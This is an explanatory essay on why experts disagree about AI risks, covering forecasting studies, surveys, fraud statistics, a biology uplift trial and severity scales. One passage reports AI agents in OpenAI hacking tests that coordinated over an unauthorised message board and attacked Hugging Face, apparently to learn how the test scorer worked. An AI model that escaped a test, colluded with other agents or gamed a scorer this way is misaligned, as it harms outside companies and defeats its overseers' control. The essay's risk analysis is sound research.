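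Language models did nearly all of this work. DeepSeek and Claude carried out each step separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. Two doctoral students then checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. This was better than an earlier version's result in November 2025, when one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109. But the students compared the arguments with summaries written by language models, and they checked only the extraction. The percentages also depend on a later step, in which the models decided where two speakers disagreed and whether the disagreement was about a forecast or a value. If all three models tend to mistake value disputes for causal ones, comparing their answers wouldn't reveal the error.

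The guests are also an unrepresentative sample of experts. One interviewer chose them, and Koçak and colleagues say his show leans towards scientific and technological arguments. Philosophers or civil rights lawyers might have argued about values much more.

### Eight weeks with the other side

Koçak and colleagues point to a very different project that reached the same conclusion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article about it in 2025.

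The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all from the institute's earlier and larger forecasting tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on reading, online discussion and video calls, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

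Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to estimate the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
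| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The groups barely changed their estimates, and much of the change had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them did so because AI risk had started to get attention from politicians and the public after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement.

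The participants then looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates. They and the researchers suggested about 250 and made forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

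This is partly a result of arithmetic and doesn't necessarily mean that evidence hardly matters. A consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates she expects to have later. If she gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance, she can see at most a 10% chance that new evidence will raise her estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Sceptics therefore have to expect small changes on average, even if a surprise could change their minds a lot.

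Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant whose estimate starts at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to a question will be "yes", which would lower her estimate to 6.2%. A "no" would raise it to 29.7%.

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

A "yes" would cut her estimate of the catastrophe's probability by three-quarters. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues use this case as an example of a question that is only 5–10% as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

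The METR question runs until 2030, and a single alarming incident wouldn't necessarily settle it, because escaping from a test doesn't show that a system can copy itself, find resources and resist being switched off. Even a clear "yes" might not lead the groups to agree. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people who already expect dangerous AI may imagine a system that defies powerful governments, while sceptics imagine one that meets the criteria only on a technicality.

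The two groups agreed much more about the distant future, so much of the disagreement about whether AI will ruin the world is about when it would happen. Severe harm, in the last row of the table, means extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI will outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

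These dates reflect different starting points, neither of which is a moral view. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the extinction of many other large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

The project can't rule out values as a source of disagreement, because it gave them very little chance to show up. The institute chose these people because they disagreed about a probability, asked them to discuss it, and had them look for forecasting questions that would change it. Rosenberg and colleagues asked a factual question, whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and didn't ask how bad that would be compared with anything else. The project is therefore weaker independent support for what Koçak and colleagues found than it first appears.

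When values did come up, participants' views didn't follow the split between the groups. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high". That person disagreed with the concerned group about the probability but may have agreed with many of them about policy. There were only 22 participants, chosen for their strong disagreement, so their answers can't show how common this attitude is among experts.

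### Do sceptics know less about the arguments?

Field's explanation is that many AI experts have never come across research on AI safety. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded.

Their answers formed two clusters. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species than software, and expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Koçak and colleagues found a similar split in the podcast debate on extinction, between guests who think of AI as a designed product and those who think its abilities and failures will exceed what its makers can foresee.

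These pictures consist mainly of claims about how AI works, which evidence can test. They don't divide experts neatly. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that the catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth seem to have agreed with both. 57% thought that some AI systems may have welfare that people should care about. That view is partly moral, and it had little connection with their other answers.

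Only 21% of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" fairly well or better, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Respondents who were more familiar with safety research tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means keeping control of systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

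Field concludes that unfamiliarity and lower concern are strongly correlated, but the correlation he reports between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that the risks are overstated is only −0.23. Differences in familiarity therefore account for about 5% of the variation in the answers. It's also unclear which causes which, since reading safety research may make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to read it. His sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

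In a small experiment, Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, three about the dangers of advanced technology and one ordinary news article, and their opinions hardly changed. A few pages may be too little to change people's minds. But the sceptical superforecasters in the adversarial collaboration read a series of essays, questioned specialists, spent 80 hours on the project and still ended with a risk estimate of 0.12%. Ignorance may explain why some machine-learning researchers dismiss the danger, but it doesn't explain why these superforecasters rated it so low.

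### Can values get into a forecast?

Values can influence people's beliefs about facts, including the probabilities they give. People may believe what suits them, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge a large body of research in which people's moral and cultural outlook affects how they interpret evidence. They studied where arguments diverge and make no claim about why people came to hold their views, so a forecast that looks purely factual in their data could still stem from a wish or a loyalty.

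Experts on both sides may have motives for their views. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its project argued that if AI safety researchers are right, they may be the most important people in history, whereas superforecasters lose little by admitting a mistake. In the podcast data, guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic, and they may have money and reputations at stake. These differences could also arise because people choose careers that fit what they already believe, or because people in industry know something about the technology that outsiders don't.

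Group loyalty could also contribute to the disagreement. For both groups in the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because participants would treat their peers' change of mind as a sign of new evidence than because they wanted to fit in, but they haven't separated the two explanations.

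The small movement between the groups also doesn't prove that anybody was biased. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% that it was complicated. People seem to find it hard to change their minds on most subjects. Even if a forecaster has a motive for bias, the forecast can still be right.

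### From one risk to a ranking

These studies mostly compare optimists and pessimists about a single risk. A ranking requires people to compare different risks, as the experts in the Delphi study did. Saeri and colleagues think their panel's disagreement over who is most vulnerable is largely empirical, because better data could show who is exposed to what. They think the disagreement over who is responsible is largely normative. For example, whether the companies that supply data and computing power should answer for harm from interacting AI systems depends on how much blame to assign to a remote cause.

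The experts' median scores for severity were close to "substantial" harm. They disagreed most sharply about how likely a catastrophe was, particularly for risks with no track record, such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and concentrated power. Cybercrime, by contrast, has a history on which to base an estimate.

That makes severity look mostly factual as well, but the scale limited what the experts could express. Saeri and colleagues concede that deciding how many deaths are as bad as systematic voter suppression requires difficult judgements, and they made those judgements themselves when they wrote the scale. An expert who thought they had undervalued democracy could give the same score as one who agreed with them.

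Koçak and colleagues' method removes disputes about priorities even more thoroughly, because the models excluded pairs that differed only in emphasis. The models also identified no clashing premises between the economist Paul Krugman, who said that automation today is not a qualitatively different threat from earlier shifts, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said that talk about controlling superhuman AI distracts from immediate problems such as lost jobs. Krugman's argument was about the pace of automation and Ng's was about which problems deserve attention, so the pair was left out of the counts. Yet Ng's argument is especially relevant to why people rank AI risks differently.

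People can agree on the facts about AI risks and still rank them differently because their values differ. In an invented example, Ana and Ben both give extinction a 1% chance, and both expect biased AI systems to deny 50 million people a job or a loan. Ana ranks extinction first because it would kill everyone. Ben ranks discrimination first because he thinks society owes most to people who are already badly off. Researchers who asked them only how likely extinction is would not find this disagreement.

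People can also disagree about the facts and still agree on the ranking. After eight weeks of argument, the two groups in the adversarial collaboration had estimates that differed by a factor of almost 170. But even the sceptics' 0.12%, multiplied by eight billion deaths, gives 9.6 million expected deaths, so a sceptic could easily join the other group in putting extinction at the top of the list.

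Nobody seems to have measured how much of the disagreement between rankings comes from values, and there are only arguments about possible causes. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) names moral questions, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim to help than future people and whether the worst off should come first. It also names beliefs about AI progress, since someone who expects very rapid progress has more reason to prepare for advanced systems now. On the factual side, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that if the main arguments for an AI-caused existential catastrophe are weak, immediate harms from AI become relatively more important, as do problems such as poverty and climate change.

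Definitions can affect a ranking before anyone compares probabilities. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) objects to language that covers only human extinction, because it implies that biased AI in policing, for instance, is not a safety issue for the people it affects. If a survey about "AI safety" uses such a narrow definition and leaves out discrimination, respondents can't rank discrimination as the worst harm.

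When people rank harms, they usually say too little to show whether their ranking depends on factual beliefs or on values. One of Field's respondents wrote that the most pressing current risk is "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not an evil AI. Tim van Erven called present harms "much more urgent" than extinction. Either could mean that these harms are more likely, that they will come sooner, or that their victims have a stronger claim to help.

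Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking experts to rank a list of AI harms and give a probability for each, then to rank the list again as if an opponent's probabilities were correct. Ana and Ben would keep their rankings, because they already agree on the probabilities. If most experts changed their rankings to match their opponents', the disagreement would be largely factual, and better evidence about AI would be more useful than further argument about what matters.

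## How far can evidence settle the probabilities?

Better evidence would improve probability estimates for some harms more than for others. AI-assisted fraud happens every day, so investigators can count cases, whereas human extinction has no past cases to count. Weapons and loss of control fall somewhere in between. Researchers can run experiments on parts of the weapons problem, and they have tests and some alarming incidents to draw on for loss of control.

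### Counting harms that already happen

The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). This is some of the most direct evidence about any AI harm, but it leaves a lot of doubt. A victim who falls for a cloned voice may never learn that a machine produced it. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI accepts its figures could be too low, and that it confirmed AI's involvement in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion that people lost to investment scams.

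Many victims also never complain to the FBI. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the reported figure, but that estimate depends heavily on an assumption about how many victims don't report. Even the complaints that are filed may understate losses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists more than 3,600 complaints about ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, but only about $32 million in losses. Some victims report no loss, and the total normally leaves out lost business and wages.

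The count could also exaggerate the harm AI does, because some of these scams would have worked without AI. According to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, reported losses from all kinds of fraud rose about 25% in 2025, to $16 billion. AI may have caused some of that increase, but we can't tell how much from the total.

For most other everyday harms, researchers rely on incident databases that volunteers and research groups compile mainly from news stories. The best known, the AI Incident Database, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters that an incident must pass to get into such a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it and report it, and then the database's compilers have to pick up the report.

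Differences at each filter multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shocking chatbot answer has a 90% chance of passing each of the four filters and a biased loan decision has a 50% chance. About 66% of the chatbot answers would reach the database, but only 6% of the loan decisions. Anyone who compared the two counts would overestimate how common the chatbot answers are, relative to the loan decisions, by a factor of about ten.

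Real databases probably have this kind of bias. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event anyone could report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, notes that databases also give too much weight to large English-speaking companies.

Trends are also hard to read. Journalists report more incidents when AI gets more public attention, but they may stop reporting them as AI becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that the second effect is much stronger. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes dividing the number of incidents by how much people use the technology, and using Google search data to correct for bursts of attention. That would partly correct the trends, but it wouldn't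 add cases that were never reported, such as that of the loan applicant who never found out why the bank turned her down.

Lost jobs pose almost the opposite problem. Payroll records show quite reliably how many young people work in jobs that AI can partly do, such as programming, and economists can compare them with young people in other jobs. It is much harder to establish why their numbers fall. A company may hire fewer junior programmers because of AI, because borrowing has become expensive, or because it hired too many a few years earlier.

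### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

A randomized experiment can isolate AI's contribution because chance decides who gets to use it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with the kind of laboratory work that goes into building a virus, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks, including producing a harmless virus.

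All the participants could use the internet. The 77 people in one group could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and superforecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. They had expected AI to more than double the success rate, and had underestimated the difficulty of the tasks.

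So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Still, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

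The trial is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot from mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic. A real attacker would have to set up a laboratory and combine the tasks into one project, which the participants didn't have to do. But an attacker could also be a trained biologist, who would notice errors that a beginner misses, or could use newer biology models, which make fewer errors. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

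No laboratory trial can show how many people want to build such a weapon, either. A 1.4-fold improvement would matter a great deal if several groups are already close to succeeding, but hardly at all if nobody is close.

### Tests and near misses

Developers can test each new model in days, whereas Hong's trial took a whole summer. But the results can be misleading. The best models outperform experts on written biology tests, yet they didn't help the beginners in Hong's trial finish the work.

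*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives a more dramatic example, a set of simulated crises in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons 95% of the time. That figure is precise, but we still don't know how a real crisis would develop or how far leaders would defer to a machine. Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that studies like this reduce our ignorance about AI risk but that most of the work remains to be done.

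Near misses are more informative because they involve real systems. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) were taking supposedly separate hacking tests at OpenAI. They communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an independent investigation published that August, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

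Before July, a sceptic could reasonably doubt that agents would break out of a test and cooperate against a real company, but after this incident that doubt is no longer reasonable. An existential catastrophe requires much more, because the systems would have to gain lasting power over people without anyone being able to stop them.

Thorstad stresses this difference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He points out that most people want money but very few would rob a bank for it, because they also care about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that AI systems will want power so much that they'll disregard everything else. Known examples of misaligned goals fall far short of that. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys started collecting the keys and ignoring the chests.

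Thorstad also finds it reassuring that language models understand morality well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. The July incident makes this less reassuring, because an agent's behaviour during a long task may not match a chatbot's answers to questions about ethics. But his main point still holds, since breaking into a company to learn about a scorer is very different from seeking permanent control of humanity. The incident is probably better evidence of how well companies can contain their AI than of what the AI would do if it had power.

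### One incident, two estimates

People can agree on what an incident shows and still reach very different probabilities, because they may start from different estimates. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability using evidence, requires a starting estimate, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and its probability if the hypothesis is false.

The numbers in this example are invented. Carla gives a loss-of-control catastrophe a 20% chance this century, and Dev gives it 0.1%. An AI agent then breaks into a real company. Both think such an incident was 90% likely if the world is heading for a catastrophe and 30% likely if it isn't, so for both of them the incident triples the odds of catastrophe.

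Carla: (0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 42.9%

Dev: (0.001 × 0.90) ÷ (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.30) = 0.3%

Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but they are now 43 percentage points apart instead of 20. Dev's estimate has tripled, though an outsider might still think he had ignored the news. He would need five equally strong incidents in all to reach 19.6%, roughly where Carla began, and by then she would be at 98.4%. The incidents would also have to be independent, because a fifth break-in with the same cause as the other four adds very little.

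In practice, Carla and Dev may also disagree about how strong the evidence is. Dev might think that break-ins are just as likely in a world where engineers find each weakness and fix it, so the incident shouldn't change his estimate. More incidents won't settle that disagreement. Carla and Dev would need evidence about whether the fixes work.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, imagines a person who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a huge AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance. When the attack happens, she raises her estimate to one in a thousand. The arithmetic that kept the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration from expecting large changes also applies here. An event she thought 1% likely can multiply her estimate by at most 100, so if her numbers were consistent she couldn't go above one in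 10,000. People who make such a jump must either have started with an estimate that was wrong by their own standards or have discovered a possibility they hadn't thought of.

### Forecasting what has never happened

Human extinction has no base rate, meaning no record of how often it happens, so the best researchers can do is ask AI experts or people who are good at predicting other things.

The most thorough attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). In it, 169 domain experts and superforecasters forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, with incentives both to be accurate and to persuade each other.

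The results for AI include some short-range forecasts that the institute could check by mid-2025.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 (median) | 3% | 0.38% |
| Three-quarters of the group were at or below | 12% | 1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 (it did) | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average probability given to four results on AI progress that came about | 24.6% | 9.7% |

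Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this as puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, especially about dates so distant that they would never have to face the answer. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried everybody else was. These findings fit that explanation but don't prove it. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would also give extreme long-range forecasts and ordinary short-range ones.

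The table shows that the experts were less surprised by the progress of AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute found little support for concluding that they are therefore right about 2100. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers all 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had an answer at the time, including ones about bioweapons and green technology, and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, the experts more so. The correlations between participants' short-range scores and their views about the risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

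The experts' lead on AI rests on only four results, which aren't independent because the same improvements in language models probably helped with all of them. Predicting AI progress is also only part of predicting extinction. A forecaster could predict every mathematics score correctly and still be wrong about whether people can control the system that achieved it.

But the check has some value. Sceptics should now have less confidence in a low estimate if their main reason for it was that powerful AI is a long way off, though those who expect powerful AI soon and think people will control it have no such reason to change their minds. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

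Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two crude formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much better than the typical individual's. This is a good reason to prefer a group's forecast to a famous person's, although averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone shares.

### The question matters as much as the answer

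The Delphi panel put the probability of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%, about 60 to 2,000 times the tournaments' estimates of 0.01% to 0.35%.

The lower thresholds that Saeri and colleagues used could explain much of the gap. Several wars and pandemics in the past century killed more than a million people, but none killed 10% of humanity, which is roughly what the tournaments required. The panel's financial threshold of $100 billion is even easier to reach. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that online scams of every kind cost Americans $148 billion in 2025. If AI had been responsible for about two-thirds of that, AI-enabled scams in the United States alone would have reached the threshold within a year.

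The two sets of forecasters may also disagree about the danger itself. Someone would have to ask the same people both questions to find out how much of the gap comes from the definition.

Even with a fixed definition, questions that seem similar can have different answers. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. If asked how likely a star is, you could reasonably say one in three, the proportion among the sides you've seen. If asked how much of the evidence positively supports a star, you would say one in six, because only one side is known to have one. If asked how far a star is possible, you would say four in six, because the three unseen sides might have stars too.

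Lohn thinks experts who give a single probability for an AI catastrophe are mixing how likely it is with how strong their evidence is. One expert who says 25% might have strong evidence that a catastrophe is avoidable three times out of four. Another might know almost nothing and have a few slight reasons for worry and three times as many for reassurance. A government would want to treat the two cases differently, perhaps by spending more on research in the second. Lohn therefore recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

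### Are these numbers good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, go further and argue that governments should ignore such probabilities. They see only three ways to justify a forecast to a sceptic. A forecaster can point to the record of similar events, but no past event is similar enough to extinction through AI. She can use a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but nobody has such a theory of AI. Or she can ask people to trust her judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor call forecasts that rest on judgement alone "feelings dressed up as numbers".

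They argue that a good track record wouldn't help, because it can't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Showing that she is the worse forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

Those enormous numbers depend on the assumption that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that very few of the questions concern rare events. A test using only rare events would be far quicker. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, she has probably been exaggerating, because that result had only a 5% chance if she was right. It is harder to answer the objection that someone who is good at predicting rare floods and bank failures may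 have no special insight into AI, so passing such a test wouldn't validate her forecasts of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and worried people are more likely to take up forecasting. They doubt that officials know what to do with the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the FTC, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower.

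Hickman replies that using words instead of numbers is worse. When an intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what phrases such as "almost certainly" meant, their answers varied widely. Numbers also let people track a changing situation. Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Over the same weeks, newspapers published confident articles on both sides of the question. The invasion began on 24 February.

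The Ukraine example shows that forecasts can be useful without a long record of identical events. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, where forecasters can learn from many past wars and crises and find out within months whether they were right. Their objection is to forecasts of extinction, so the example doesn't rebut it.

A better reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor can't avoid probabilities either. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, a claim that compares the probability of extinction under two policies. One reader of their essay objected that if the uncertainty is as deep as they say, they can't be confident of that claim. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, but the same reader wondered whether those policies would be enough if the risk is high.

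A rough number can still be useful if the decision doesn't depend on its exact value. In the invented table that compared extinction, a pandemic and medical errors, extinction became the greatest risk at a probability of 0.25%, and reducing it became the best use of $100 million at just over 1.1%. Setting aside that the table covered only thirty years, the tournament's medians, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, are both above 0.25%, but only the experts' is above 1.1%. So the typical superforecaster and the typical expert would agree on the greatest risk but disagree about where to send the money. Someone who distrusts both numbers, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, would have no reason to accept either conclusion.

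### How much evidence is enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI, while their opponents often put it on the companies that build AI. No fact about AI settles who is right, because the answer depends on whether a needless restriction is worse than a preventable disaster.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call the risk of such a mistake inductive risk. Rudner wrote that we should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

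If a needless delay to an AI system does 1 unit of harm and a missed disaster does 99, delay is the better choice whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in 100. If the disaster does only 9 units of harm, the chance has to be above 1 in 10. These numbers are invented, but two officials who weigh the harm of a disaster this differently could agree on all the evidence, both put the chance at 5%, and still reach opposite decisions.

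Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report how probable it is and leave others to decide what to do. This is also more practical, because one finding may inform many decisions with different stakes, and no single standard of proof would suit them all.

Hong and colleagues came close to following this advice. In their trial, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The conventional limit is 5%, so they reported no significant difference. But they also published the 6% figure, so an official who worries more about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm may still decide that the result is cause for concern.

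Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 6% has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 6%, and has to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. This argument seems a little hasty, since a scientist can report a figure with a margin of error and without treating it as settled.

The philosopher Heather Douglas gave a stronger reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She pointed out that scientists make choices long before they calculate a probability, and that errors in those choices also have consequences. Her main example was research on whether dioxins cause cancer, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about how many showed tumours. In a borderline case, calling the tissue cancerous risks needless regulation, while calling it healthy risks harm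 to the public, and someone who sees only the final probability can't undo the pathologist's choice.

The evidence about AI depends on many choices of this kind. The FBI has to decide which complaints count as AI-related. METR had to interpret what the agents in July were trying to do. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the trial, for practical reasons and before they knew who had used AI. Each of these choices can be reasonable and still change the result.

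Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing their raw data and showing how the result changes under other choices, so that readers with different values can check the choices they care about. When people can count or test a harm, these choices usually change the answer only within limits. For example, no reasonable choice would turn the four people who finished the biology tasks with AI into the 27% that the forecasters expected. No such data constrain estimates of extinction, so values and temperament can influence them much more.

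## Can deaths, money and lost rights be put on one scale?

Even if forecasters knew the probability of every AI risk, anyone ranking the risks would still have to compare a pandemic that kills people, fraud that takes their money, and a rigged election that takes away their say in government. That requires an exchange rate between harms, which sets how much of one is as bad as a given amount of another. At $1 million a death, for example, a $10 million fraud is as bad as ten deaths.

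### The Delphi study's severity scale

Saeri and colleagues had to make comparisons like this before sending out their survey. They adapted two existing frameworks into a grid that defines their five levels for ten kinds of harm. Here are four of the ten, slightly shortened.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities | Contained breach of basic data |
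| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people |
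| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state |

A harm needs to meet the threshold in only one column to reach a given level. A financial crash that kills nobody reaches the top level at $100 billion in losses, and a pandemic reaches it at a million deaths. If the two thresholds are treated as equivalent, each death is valued at $100,000.

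The rate differs elsewhere on the scale. At the bottom of level 3, one death is grouped with a loss of $1 million (if "casualties" means deaths). At the top of level 4, a million deaths are grouped with a loss of $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. Presumably nobody on the team believes a death matters a hundred times less in a large disaster than in a small one.

The implied value of $100,000 per death is partly an accident. In an earlier version of the survey, catastrophic losses began at $10 billion. Six experts who tried it out while thinking aloud considered this too low, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion, which multiplied the implied value of a death by ten, although nobody had argued that deaths should count for more. The change also left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss now falls between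 levels 4 and 5.

The columns for rights are even odder, with systematic voter suppression on the same level as one person's death, and a leak of personal data about two million people on the same level as an authoritarian takeover. Companies have leaked that much data many times, and few of their customers would consider those leaks as bad as a takeover.

Saeri and colleagues warn that the same level might not be equivalent from one column to the next. For example, they say authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship that nobody can remove, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also think some experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that experts may have imagined different ways of reaching the same level.

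Taking this warning into account could overturn the ranking. The panel gave power centralisation an 18.0% chance of catastrophe and weapons 21.0%. If every power-centralisation catastrophe were a lock-in as bad as 100 million deaths, and every weapons catastrophe killed exactly one million people, the expected harms would be equivalent to 18 million and 210,000 deaths respectively. Those assumptions are extreme, because power can be concentrated in milder ways and weapons can kill far more than a million people. But they show how much the near-tie at the top of the list depends on the scale.

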